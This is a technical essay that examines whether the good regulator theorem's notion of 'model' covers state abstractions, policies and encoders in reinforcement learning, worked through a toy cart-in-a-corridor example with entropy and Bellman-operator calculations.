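# Do decision-relevant abstractions count as models under the good regulator theorem?

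## The theorem, the abstractions and the question

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It comes from Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, whose title states their conclusion. They use "regulator" for the part that responds to a system so as to control the outcome, such as an airport's control tower or the brain of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. In the abstract, they write that "any regulator that is maximally both successful and simple" must be "isomorphic with the ...". An isomorphism is ordinarily a one-to-one match of structure that loses nothing. The theorem in the body of the paper is weaker. It establishes that the events of the simplest of the best regulators are a function of the system's events, so the same state of the system always draws the same response.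 Such a function can send many states to one response, and so can lose much of the detail about the system. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the living brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Its researchers cite the theorem because it seems to settle whether an agent that performs well must contain a model of its world. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) calls the theorem the classical statement on what a competent agent must have learned about its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal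 model of it, and suggests reading this as a more precise, causal version of the 1970 result. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reconstruct a fixed environment's transition probabilities from the choices alone of an agent that pursues many different goals in it.

Most of these authors treat the theorem as a forerunner, and some doubt that it shows much. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem's "model" could be a constant function, which assigns the same action to every state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) credits the theorem with inspiring many people but says its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note that many artificial-life systems perform tasks apparently without a model.

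Another line of work in reinforcement learning asks what an agent may safely ignore. Rosas (2026) writes in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* that "good control rarely requires tracking every detail of the environment." Researchers in this area build abstractions, which are smaller versions of a task, omitting distinctions that do not affect the agent's decisions. If an agent keeps only what its decisions require, is what it keeps still a model of the system? The answer depends on what "model" means, and working it out requires some definitions and an example small enough to check by hand.

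### Decision processes and the corridor

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as five parts, $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma\rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking that action in that state. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

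A cart stands at one of five positions in a corridor, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A lamp on the wall flips with probability one half in each step and affects nothing. A state consists of the cart's position and whether the lamp is on, so there are ten states, and the agent sees both parts. The agent has three actions, left and right, which move the cart by one position, and stay, which leaves it in place. A cart that runs against the wall at either end also stays where it is. The reward is 1 for every step the cart spends at position 0 and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the cart is at position 1 with the lamp on and the agent chooses right, the cart moves to position 2, and the lamp is equally likely to be on or off.

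A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, in every state, an action or a probability for each action. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(S_0,A_0) + \gamma\, r(S_1,A_1) + \gamma^2 r(S_2,A_2) + \dots \;\big|\; S_0 = s \,\big].$$

The function $v_\pi$ is the policy's value function. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the discount's effect with a strip of cells much like the corridor, where the only reward comes on entering the goal at one end. With a discount factor of 0, only the last step into the goal has any value. With a factor of 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer one direction, since it will reach the goal eventually either way. A factor of 0.9 favours the shortest path. In the corridor, the discount also prevents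 a cart parked at the centre from collecting an infinite sum.

The Bellman operator of a policy turns one function on states into another:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \,\Big].$$

Here $v$ is any guess at how good the states are. The operator replaces it with one step of real reward plus the discounted guess for wherever the agent lands, and one such replacement is a Bellman update. Repeated updates converge on $v_\pi$ from any starting guess, as Grimm and colleagues note. If one takes the best action in each state instead of averaging over the policy's actions, the result is the Bellman optimality operator:

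$$(\mathcal{T} v)(s) = \max_{a} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \,\Big].$$

Each application of $\mathcal{T}$ multiplies the largest error, measured against the optimal value function $v^*$, by at most $\gamma$, so $v^*$ is the only function that $\mathcal{T}$ leaves unchanged.

A cart that stays at the centre earns 1 in this step and in every later one, so the optimal value there is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. From position 1 or −1 the cart needs one step to reach the centre and earns nothing in that step, so the value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. From 2 or −2 it is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. Neither the reward nor the cart's movement depends on the lamp, so the optimal values from left to right are 8.1, 9, 10, 9 and 8.1 whether the lamp is on or off.

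Comparing the actions in each state confirms that no other behaviour does better. At position 1, moving left is worth 9, staying is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, and moving right is worth $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$. At position 2, moving left is worth 8.1 and the other two actions are worth 7.29. At the centre, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. The left half mirrors the right. So the five values satisfy the optimality equation, and every state has exactly one best action, which is to move towards the centre, or to stay if the cart is already there.

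A computer would reach the same result by repeating an update. If it starts with a guess of 0 everywhere, the first update gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the second gives (0, 0.9, 1.9, 0.9, 0), and the third gives (0.81, 1.71, 2.71, 1.71, 0.81). The largest error shrinks by 10% with each update, from 10 to 9, 8.1 and then 7.29.

### Encoders, latents and partitions

When observations are large, as camera images are, designers often have the agent compress them before it chooses an action. Murphy remarks that this can encourage the agent to focus on the relevant parts of the signal. The encoder is the function that turns observations into the agent's internal state, which is called the latent. In an MDP the observation reveals the whole state, so an encoder is a function $\phi: S \to Z$ from states to latents. Rosas also allows random encoders, which assign each state a probability distribution over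 latents. When the observation hides part of the state, the agent must use its history. Yamin and colleagues write the memory at time $t$ as $M_t = f(h_t)$, where the history $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far.

An encoder puts a hard limit on the agent. If two states have the same latent and the policy has access only to the latent, then the agent must behave in the same way in both. For many purposes it therefore matters little what the latents look like, and what counts is which states share one. Any map $f$ on the states sorts them into groups, with $s$ and $s'$ in one group exactly when $f(s) = f(s')$. This grouping is the partition of the map. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the algebraic term "kernel" for the relation between states that a map sends to the same value. Several maps on the ten corridor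 states give quite different partitions:

| Map | Groups of positions | Lamp distinguished? | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | each position alone | yes | 10 |
| Position | each position alone | no | 5 |
| Optimal value | {−2, 2}, {−1, 1}, {0} | no | 3 |
| Optimal action | {−2, −1}, {0}, {1, 2} | no | 3 |
| Any constant | all together | no | 1 |

The third and fourth rows both have three groups, but neither partition refines the other. Optimal value groups −1 with 1, although their optimal actions are opposite, so an agent whose latent held only the value of its state could not tell which way to steer. Optimal action groups 1 with 2, although their values differ. "What matters for decisions" can therefore mean at least two things, even in a corridor. Position is enough to determine both, but it is finer than necessary for either.

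Three kinds of abstraction from reinforcement learning might count as models under the theorem. A bisimulation quotient is the system produced by merging states that have, under every action, equal rewards and equal chances of entering each merged group. An MDP homomorphism maps one decision process to another, preserving rewards and transitions, and may rename the actions differently in each state. Two models are value equivalent when they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions.

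The word "model" changes meaning in that last sentence. For Grimm and colleagues, a model is a pair $(r, p)$ of rewards and transition probabilities that an agent can use to plan. For Conant and Ashby, the regulator itself is the model because of how its events depend on the system's, and the term "Conant–Ashby model" will refer to that sense. "Value equivalence" also has two uses. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* applies it to states with equal values, as in the third row of the table, and warns that two states may have equal values by accident, because differences in their immediate rewards and in their futures cancel out. Here the term refers only to models.

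### The one-shot corridor

The 1970 theorem has no rewards and no sequence of steps. A system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. To apply the theorem directly, the corridor needs a version with a single decision. The cart starts somewhere, the lamp is on or off, and the regulator gives one command: drive left until the centre or a wall, stay, or drive right until the centre or a wall. A cart that sets out from the centre keeps going until it meets the wall. The outcome is the final position:

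| Starting position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive left | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Drive right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the theorem's notation, the ten states form the set $S$ and the three commands form the set $R$. Conant and Ashby judge success by the entropy of the outcome, a measure of scatter that is 0 when the outcome is always the same. Suppose all five starting positions are equally likely. A regulator that always commands "stay" leaves the scatter at about 2.32 bits. One that always commands "drive left" ends at −2 three times in five and at 0 otherwise, which gives about 0.97 bits. To reach 0 bits, the regulator must bring every cart to the same place, and the centre is the only final position that appears in all five columns. Each starting position has exactly one command that leads there. The best regulator therefore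 drives right from −2 and −1, stays at 0, and drives left from 1 and 2, whether the lamp is on or off.

That rule is a function from $S$ to $R$, and its partition is the same as that of the optimal action in the step-by-step corridor. The partitions match partly because of the layout. Entropy is lowest when the outcome is constant, whatever that outcome is. If the cart could finish at position 2 from every start, a regulator that always parked it there would score as well as one that always parked it at the centre. Unlike entropy, a reward function can rank one constant outcome above another.

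The first of three questions about each abstraction is whether there is a map from the system's states to it. The theorem's conclusion requires only such a map, and even a constant function is one, so we may learn very little from finding one.

A map preserves transitions if "act, then abstract" gives the same result as "abstract, then act in the abstract system". In the step-by-step corridor, the map to position preserves them, because the present position and the action determine the next position whatever the lamp does. The map to the optimal action does not, because it puts positions 1 and 2 in one group. A step to the left takes the cart from 1 to the centre but from 2 only to 1, so the group and the action together do not determine the next group.

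*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) separates the claim that an optimal controller can use a certain internal representation from the claim that every good controller must use it. In the corridor, an agent that distinguishes all ten states, including the lamp's, can steer perfectly. So can an agent that distinguishes only three groups of states, one for each optimal action. Perfect steering therefore doesn't require an agent to track the lamp or to tell position 1 from position 2.

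## What Conant and Ashby's definition of a model requires

Conant and Ashby try several definitions of "model" before they settle on one. They begin with an example everyone would accept, a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral at about one-hundredth scale. But a relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, so it needs a separate vertical scale, and a Mercator map has distortions that can't be described by scaling each direction separately. A subway map keeps only the connections between stations. Models that run in time vary just as much. A flow of electrons can accurately reproduce the flow of groundwater under Arizona, but a model sailing boat doesn't behave in proportion to the full-sized one. They find no natural boundary where such things stop being models.

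They then consider whether isomorphism could supply the boundary, and find that it too comes in many versions. Two relations, such as "is next to" on two sets of stations, are isomorphic if a one-to-one renaming of the stations turns one relation into the other. Mathematicians can loosen this by using different renamings for the two sides of the relation, by letting a renaming merge several elements, or by requiring one relation only to be part of the other. Loosening it this far brings Conant and Ashby back to a formula they had already used to define good regulation, numbered (1) in their paper:

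$$\rho \subset [\psi^{-1}(G)]\,\sigma. \qquad (1)$$

Here $\sigma$ gives the system event that each disturbance causes (they write $\phi$ for it in this formula and $\sigma$ later), and $\rho$ gives the regulator's event for the same disturbance. The mapping $\psi$ takes a regulator event and a system event to an outcome, and $G$ is the set of good outcomes. $\psi^{-1}(G)$ is then the set of event pairs that lead to good outcomes, and the formula requires the regulator to answer every disturbance with an event that forms one of those pairs with the system's event. *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), a blog post prompted by Ashby's account of regulation as a game, reads the formula similarly, as picking out the regulator's good moves from the part of the outcome table that holds goal values. In the one-shot corridor, if the centre is the only good outcome, the good pairs match each starting position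 with the best regulator's command for it. Conant and Ashby remark that the formula "evidently implies some '-morphic' relation" between regulator and system, but they don't specify which.

### Homomorphisms of groups and machines

For something more exact they go to group theory, where the idea of isomorphism began. A group is a set with an operation, such as addition, that combines any two elements into a third and obeys a few rules. If $\delta$ is the operation of one group and $\delta'$ that of another, the second group is a homomorph of the first when some mapping $h$ satisfies, for all elements $e_i$ and $e_j$,

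$$\delta'[h(e_i), h(e_j)] = h[\delta(e_i, e_j)]. \qquad (2)$$

Suppose $h$ sends every whole number to "even" or "odd". Adding 3 and 5 and then taking the parity of 8 gives "even", and so does combining "odd" with "odd" directly. The mapping keeps only the parity of each number, but it preserves addition. If a mapping between two groups preserves the group operation in this way, and is also one-to-one and reaches every element of the second group, the groups are isomorphic.

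Hartmanis and Stearns extended this in 1966 to machines, and Conant and Ashby adopt their definition as the next candidate. A machine in state $s$ that receives input $i$ moves to state $\delta(s,i)$ and gives output $\lambda(s,i)$. A second machine, with $\delta'$ and $\lambda'$, is a homomorphism of the first if there are three mappings, $h_1$ on states, $h_2$ on inputs and $h_3$ on outputs, such that for every $s$ and $i$

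$$h_1[\delta(s,i)] = \delta'[h_1(s), h_2(i)], \qquad h_3[\lambda(s,i)] = \lambda'[h_1(s), h_2(i)]. \qquad (3)$$

A two-digit counter adds one each time someone presses its button and goes from 99 back to 0. A smaller counter does the same with only the last digit. If the large counter stands at 37, pressing the button and then dropping the tens gives 8, and so does dropping the tens and then pressing the button. The left-hand equation means that $h_1$ preserves transitions in this way, which is close to what a bisimulation quotient requires of a stochastic system. The right-hand equation makes the outputs match too, and the reference entry *semiautomaton homomorphism* gives it in the same form for machines with outputs.

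A looser variant replaces $h_1$ and $h_2$ with a single mapping $h_4$ on inputs and states together:

$$\delta'[h_4(s,i)] = h_4[\delta(s,i)]. \qquad (4)$$

The new name of an input may now depend on the state. In the corridor, "left" from position 1 and "right" from position −1 could count as the same move towards the centre. MDP homomorphisms also allow this. Equation (4) seems to contain a slip, because $h_4$ takes a state and an input, but $\delta(s,i)$ is only a state. Keeping $h_1$ for the states fixes this: $h_1[\delta(s,i)] = \delta'[h_4(s,i)]$.

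The "black box" definition drops the internal states altogether. If $\mu$ and $\mu'$ take each box's inputs to its outputs, the second box is a homomorphism of the first when some $h$ satisfies, for every input $i$,

$$\mu'[h(i)] = h[\mu(i)]. \qquad (5)$$

For example, one box might double a length in inches and the other a length in centimetres, with $h$ converting inches to centimetres. It doesn't matter whether one converts before or after doubling. Conant and Ashby add a decoder, which recovers another box's input from its output, and a weaker decoder, which recovers only the class to which the input belonged. They concede that, with so many candidates for what counts as a model, one could establish almost any claim, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions.

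### The relation that the theorem uses

They nevertheless pick one case as worth a theorem. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible, and the theorem is that the events of the simplest optimal regulator are related to the system's events by a mapping $h: S \to R$. In the notation of the earlier definitions, the relation is

$$\exists h\ \forall i:\quad \rho(i) = h[\sigma(i)]. \qquad (8)$$

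The system and the regulator receive the same input $i$. In the one-shot corridor, $i$ is whatever placed the cart and set the lamp, $\sigma(i)$ is the resulting state, and $\rho(i)$ is the command. So relation (8) requires that the state alone determine the command.

Unlike the machine homomorphism (3), relation (8) has no $\delta$ or $\delta'$. It links the regulator's present event to the system's present event and puts no condition on what either does next. Conant and Ashby thus give two definitions that require transitions to be preserved, (3) and (4), but prove their theorem about (8), which does not. In the step-by-step corridor, the map from each state to its optimal action satisfies (8) because it is a function of the state, but fails (3) because it does not preserve transitions.

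Conant and Ashby describe (8) as essentially the black-box form (5), but it only loosely resembles (5). In (5) the same mapping translates both inputs and outputs, whereas in (8) both sides receive the same untranslated input and $h$ acts only on the output.

Later writers often call $h$ a homomorphism. Virgo and colleagues say that a Conant–Ashby model requires "a homomorphism of some kind" from the system to the regulator, which they explain as the regulator behaving roughly like a coarse-grained version of the system. In support they quote the phrase "'-morphic' relation", but Conant and Ashby used it about the goal formula (1), not about (8). The description is still right in one sense, because $h$ is a homomorphism of machines without memory. If we treat the system and the regulator each as a machine with a single internal state, the left-hand equation in (3) holds automatically, because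 the state never changes. If $h_2$ also leaves the inputs as they are, the right-hand equation becomes $h_3[\sigma(i)] = \rho(i)$, which is relation (8).

That is nearly the reverse of the usual way to simplify a machine. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, homomorphism of* calls a mapping between two machines a "state homomorphism" when it changes only the states and leaves the inputs and outputs the same. A state homomorphism can merge states but must preserve how they follow one another. Relation (8) merges outputs and has no succession of states to preserve. The phrase "coarse-grained version of the system" is therefore accurate for a single event but misleading for behaviour over time.

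Conant and Ashby encourage the stronger reading in a comment after their proof. They distinguish regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance directly from those that sense only its effect on the system. A cow whose skin feels a cold wind can warm itself before its blood cools, but a centre in its brain that responds to blood temperature can act only after that temperature falls. When regulator and system both receive the disturbance directly, they write, the modelling is "stronger", and the regulator must be a "homo- or isomorphism" of the system. Their reason is that the two have the same input and a mapping relates their outputs. This restates relation (8) and adds no condition on transitions.

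### The same relation in terms of partitions

Relation (8) holds exactly when the regulator gives the same response to any two inputs that put the system in the same state, a condition that is easier to test. Suppose a suitable $h$ exists, and inputs $i$ and $j$ lead to the same state. Then $\rho(i) = h[\sigma(i)] = h[\sigma(j)] = \rho(j)$. Conversely, if inputs that lead to the same state always get the same response, we can define $h$ by assigning that response to the state. If no input produces a state, $h$ can assign it any response.

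If a radio in the corridor is not part of the state, a regulator that drives right from −1 when the radio is playing and stays there when it is silent is not a Conant–Ashby model, because it gives two commands for the same state. The lamp is part of the state, so a regulator can respond to it or ignore it and be a Conant–Ashby model either way. The definition allows a regulator's commands to differ only between different states, and it doesn't require them to differ at all. The best regulator in the one-shot corridor does distinguish three groups of positions, but this follows from the outcome table, in which no command brings the cart to the centre from both sides, and not from the definition of a model.

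### The proof

Conant and Ashby discuss three ways to judge a regulator. One could ask whether every outcome falls in the good set $G$, or whether the outcomes have a small root-mean-square on some numerical scale, or whether their entropy is small. They choose entropy because it needs no scale. It works even where people can only sort the outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. If $Z$ is the set of outcomes and $p(z_k)$ is the probability of outcome $z_k$, the entropy in bits is

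$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\,\log_2 p(z_k).$$

In the one-shot corridor with uniform starting positions, the best regulator has an outcome entropy of $-1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$ bits. "Always drive left" leads to two outcomes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so its outcome entropy is $0.6 \times 0.737 + 0.4 \times 1.322 \approx 0.97$ bits.

The proof allows regulators to respond at random. It describes each regulator by a conditional distribution $p(R \mid S)$, which gives the probability of every response in every state. The system's distribution $p(S)$ and the outcome mapping $\psi$ are fixed, so choosing $p(R \mid S)$ determines $p(Z)$ and hence $H(Z)$.

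Most of the work is in a lemma: in any given state, all the responses that an optimal regulator ever uses lead to the same outcome. Suppose this were false. In some state $s_j$, the regulator would then give positive probability to two responses, $r_1$ and $r_2$, with different outcomes, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Call the overall probabilities of these outcomes $a$ and $b$, with $a$ at least as large as $b$. Now change the regulator slightly, so that in state $s_j$ it uses $r_1$ a little more often and $r_2$ a little less. This raises $a$ to $a + \varepsilon$ and lowers $b$ to $b - \varepsilon$, and leaves the other outcomes as they were. The entropy changes with $\varepsilon$ at the rate

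$$\frac{dH}{d\varepsilon} = \log_2 \frac{b - \varepsilon}{a + \varepsilon},$$

which is negative, because the numerator is smaller than the denominator. The altered regulator has lower entropy than one that was already optimal, which is impossible. (The argument needs $s_j$ to have positive probability. What a regulator would do in a state that never occurs has no effect on the entropy.)

The corridor example illustrates the lemma. Suppose a regulator behaves perfectly except at position 1, where it tosses a fair coin between "drive left" and "stay". The cart then finishes at the centre nine times in ten and at position 1 once in ten, for an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Shifting probability towards "drive left" lowers the entropy until it reaches 0. If the regulator always chose "stay" at position 1, the split would be 0.8 to 0.2 and the entropy 0.72 bits. Tossing a coin between commands with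 different outcomes is therefore never the best choice, because always using one of the two gives a lower entropy.

By the lemma, an optimal regulator may still randomise in a state, but only among responses that lead to the same outcome. Giving probability 1 to any one of these responses in each state therefore changes no outcome and keeps $H(Z)$ at its minimum. The regulator then has exactly one response to each state, and this assignment is the mapping $h$. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator "in an obvious sense". They acknowledge that other optimal regulators need not be models, and call those "unnecessarily complex". The "every" in their title is therefore too strong, as Virgo and colleagues point out.

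The theorem also doesn't imply that every model is an optimal regulator. "Always drive left" is a function of the state, so it is a Conant–Ashby model, but it leaves 0.97 bits of entropy. Only one of the $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ functions from the ten corridor states to the three commands is optimal. Conant and Ashby conclude that anyone looking for the best regulator can search only the functions from $S$ to $R$ and ignore the infinitely many random rules.

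### What the proof assumes

The distribution $p(R \mid S)$ lets the response depend on the exact state of the system, so the proof assumes that the regulator can observe that state or something that reveals it. A regulator that observes the cart only imprecisely might be unable to carry out the optimal $h$. The proof also assumes that the response and the state together determine the outcome.

Conant and Ashby also assume, for convenience, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. They say that dropping this assumption would complicate the proof without affecting anything essential, and the corridor example supports this. Without the command "stay", a cart that starts at the centre must run to one wall or the other. An optimal regulator brings carts from the other four positions to the centre and always sends this one to the same wall. The entropy is 0.72 bits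 whichever wall it is, so there are two optimal distributions. A regulator that tosses a coin between the walls produces three outcomes, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a higher entropy of 0.92 bits. The lemma applies to each optimal regulator separately, so having two optimal distributions does not affect the conclusion.

In the same altered corridor, the best mapping depends on $p(S)$. Suppose the cart starts at the centre six times in ten and at each other position once in ten. "Always drive left" then finishes at −2 with probability 0.8 and at the centre with probability 0.2. The outcome entropy is 0.72 bits, and no regulator does better. The rule that was best under uniform positions now gives 0.97 bits, because most carts start at the centre and end at a wall. Conant and Ashby allow for slow changes in $p(S)$. The theorem holds over any period in which $p(S)$ is roughly constant,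 and as $p(S)$ drifts, the best regulator becomes what they call a time-varying model. Here the new "model" gives the same command in all ten states.

### What "simplest" leaves in

In the original one-shot corridor, only one command leads to the centre from each position, so the lemma alone determines the regulator and the requirement that it be "simplest" adds nothing. The requirement matters if we restore "stay" and suppose that the motor will not start when the cart is already at the centre. All three commands then leave a centred cart where it is, so a regulator could choose among them at random there and still keep the outcome's entropy at zero. The theorem excludes such a regulator as unnecessarily complex.

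The theorem does not exclude a regulator that, at the centre, commands "drive left" when the lamp is on and "drive right" when it is off. This rule is a function of the state, its entropy is zero, and all its probabilities are ones and zeroes, which is all that "simplest" means in the proof. Nine such rules are optimal, because the regulator can choose any of three commands with the lamp on and any of three with it off. Six of the nine respond to the lamp, although it makes no difference to anything, and the theorem does not distinguish them from the three that ignore it.

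A different notion of simplicity would separate them, such as preferring the regulator whose own events have the lowest entropy. The lamp-reading rule above uses "left" and "right" equally often, so its entropy is 1 bit. A rule that always commands "drive left" at the centre uses "left" three times in five, so its entropy is 0.97 bits, which is lower than any lamp-reading rule can reach. Conant and Ashby impose no such condition. Their notion of simplicity rules out random choices but allows needless distinctions, so the theorem does not guarantee that a good regulator keeps only what matters for its decisions.

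### Actions or internal states

In all these examples the regulator's events have been commands. On that reading, $h$ is a deterministic policy, and the "model" is a list of what to do in each state. Erdogan's *good regulator theorem* (2021), a short note on what the result means for reinforcement learning, likewise treats the model as the optimal action for each state. Erdogan worked from a tutorial rather than the 1970 paper, but Conant and Ashby similarly write in their informal restatement that "the regulator's actions are merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

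When Conant and Ashby introduce $R$, however, they define it as the set of events in the regulator, meaning the values of the variables that compose it. For the airport, these are events in the control tower. For the hunter, they are variables in his brain, and his gun counts as part of the system. On this reading, $h$ maps the system's states to the regulator's internal states, so it is an encoder and its values are latents.

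We can separate the two readings by describing an agent as a Moore machine, as Virgo and colleagues do for their own theorem. A Moore machine has a set of internal states, a readout function that turns the internal state into an action, and an update function that turns the old internal state and a sensor reading into a new internal state. In the one-shot setting there is no earlier state, so an encoder sets the internal state and the readout turns it into the command. If the internal state is a function of the system's state, then so is the command, but the converse does not hold. Suppose the corridor regulator contains a spare switch that flips at random and that the readout ignores. Its commands are still a function of the cart's position, but its internal state is not, because the same cart and lamp states can occur with either setting of the switch. The internal state and the command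 can also partition the system's states differently, since an encoder may separate states that need the same command.

The proof works for either choice of $R$, so long as the regulator's event and the system's state together determine the outcome. A hunter's brain state could meet this condition by determining how he aims. But requiring the "simplest" regulator then excludes much more, because any internal variation that the system's present state does not account for makes the regulator unnecessarily complex, whether from an idle switch or a memory of earlier events. Conant and Ashby say that their formulation covers regulation with memory if one defines the sets suitably, which here would mean counting the relevant past as part of the system's state.

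The theorem better supports the action reading. The mapping $\psi$ takes the regulator's event straight to an outcome, with no readout in between, and the proof uses only which outcome each response produces. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021) similarly argues that the proof shows a good regulator is equivalent to one that reconstructs the system's state and then responds to it, not that the regulator actually does this reconstruction internally. Conant and Ashby need the internal reading for their conclusion about the brain, since saying that the brain models its environment is a claim about what happens inside it. Their definition of $R$ permits that reading, but the theorem then covers only brains without idle variation, and it is hard to see why a successful brain should have none.

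In reinforcement learning, the internal reading is the relevant one for abstractions, because an abstraction of states is a candidate encoder. This reading is very easy to satisfy. If an agent computes its latent from the state by a fixed function, relation (8) holds by construction, regardless of which states the function merges or how badly the agent performs.

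## The objection that the definition is too weak, and stricter definitions

Critics argue that policies and encoders satisfy relation (8) so easily that the definition is too weak to justify the word "model". They object to different weaknesses, though, so a reply to one objection may not answer another.

### Identity functions, constants and policies

johnswentworth calls the notion of model "rather silly", because an identity function satisfies it. However complex the system is, a regulator that takes in the system's state and returns it unchanged is a function of that state. In the corridor, a cable that carries the cart's position and the lamp's setting to a display would qualify. The cable loses no information, so the complaint can't be that the regulator knows too little about the present. The trouble is that the proof hands the regulator the exact state, which leaves nothing to work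 out. And a copy of the present state contains no rule for what comes next.

A constant function has the opposite defect. Suppose the floor of the one-shot corridor slopes down to the centre from both ends, so that a cart left alone rolls there and stops. The other two commands work as before. "Stay" now brings the cart to the centre from all five positions, so a regulator that always commands "stay", whatever the state, has an outcome entropy of 0. Of the 59,049 functions from states to commands, 256 are optimal on this floor, because two commands lead to the centre from each of the eight off-centre states and one does from each of the two central states. One of the 256 is constant, and 240 give a command that depends on the lamp in at least one position. All 256 are Conant–Ashby models, and all count as "simplest" because they are deterministic.

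Another objection is to the word "model", since on the action reading it refers only to a policy. Researchers in reinforcement learning distinguish model-based methods, which predict the effects of actions and use the predictions to plan, from model-free methods, which learn what to do without such predictions. A model-free method that ends with one fixed action for each state has produced a Conant–Ashby model, so the theorem can't settle whether an agent needs to be model-based. A policy may also contain little information about transitions. In the corridor example, if the cart's wheels stick so that its attempts to move succeed half the time instead of always, the best policy is still to head for the centre, and the list of ten commands stays the same.

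Richens and colleagues do not consider a deterministic policy meaningful evidence that an agent has a model of its environment. This seems right, because an agent that chose its ten commands at random and kept to them would also have a deterministic policy. An agent that planned with perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities, on the other hand, might have a non-deterministic policy because it chose randomly between two equally good actions. Richens and colleagues reserve the term "world model" for an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error.

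### Random encoders

The objection is more damaging under the latent reading, because performance no longer matters. Suppose a designer rolls a die for each of the ten corridor states to assign it one of three latents, and never changes the assignment. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible encoders, and every one satisfies relation (8). Only six of them let a policy steer perfectly. These give one latent to all the states that require "left", another to those that require "right" and the third to those that require "stay", and there are six ways to assign the three latents to the three actions.

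With more latents, a random encoder is usually harmless. If the designer draws from 1,000 latents instead of three, all ten states get different latents about 96 times in 100. A policy can then steer perfectly by learning which command to give for each latent, so good performance doesn't show that the encoder has learned anything.

Relation (8) excludes only encoders that give the same state different latents on different occasions, which the stochastic encoders that Rosas allows may do. Any fixed way of merging states, including the bisimulation quotient, satisfies the relation.

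### How one might defend the definition

Conant and Ashby admit that almost any claim is true under suitable definitions, so they can't fairly be accused of carelessness, but this admission doesn't make relation (8) any stronger. The caveat is also missing from their abstract, where they conclude that making a model is "necessary".

A better defence starts from Conant and Ashby's remark that modelling is "stronger" when the regulator and the system receive the same input. If the regulator sees only that input, it can't simply copy the system's state. johnswentworth thinks they intended this version, and points out that the proof still works as long as the input determines the state.

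A version of the one-shot corridor without the lamp shows the effect of the change. The cart begins at the centre and receives two pushes, each of which moves it one position left, one position right, or not at all. The regulator observes the pushes but not the cart. The nine possible sequences of pushes lead to five positions. There are $3^9 = 19{,}683$ rules that assign a command to every sequence, but only $3^5 = 243$ of them give the same command whenever the cart ends up in the same place. Relation (8) now excludes about 99% of the rules, because it requires the regulator to ignore how the cart got to its position.

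However, three of the remaining 243 rules are constant, and one of those is optimal on the sloping floor. The relation also doesn't require the regulator to compute the position. On the flat floor, a regulator could command the direction opposite to the first push, unless the second push cancelled the first, in which case it commands "stay". If there was no first push, it uses the second instead. This rule is optimal and never distinguishes position 1 from position 2.

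The shared-input version matters for encoders that work from camera images. Two photographs of the same cart in the same place differ slightly in grain, and a random network with fixed weights will usually give them different latents and so fail relation (8). An encoder that has learned to ignore the grain passes. But this result depends on what counts as part of the system's state. The corridor's state includes the lamp even though the lamp affects nothing, and if it also included the grain, the random network would pass again. In an MDP the agent observes the state itself, so two observations of the same state cannot differ and this defence does not apply.

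A more modest defence treats relation (8) as necessary but not sufficient for being a model. An agent in the step-by-step corridor seems to be a counterexample. It can't see the cart and senses only when the cart bumps into a wall. It moves the cart left until it registers a bump, then moves it right twice and keeps it there. The cart always finishes at the centre, and it seems natural to say that the agent keeps track of the cart after the bump. Yet at position −1 the agent commands "left" on the way to the wall and "right" on the way back, so neither its command nor its internal state is a function of the cart's position. One could repair this by counting past bumps as part of the system's state, as Conant and Ashby suggest for regulators with memory, but then the "system" includes the agent's own history.

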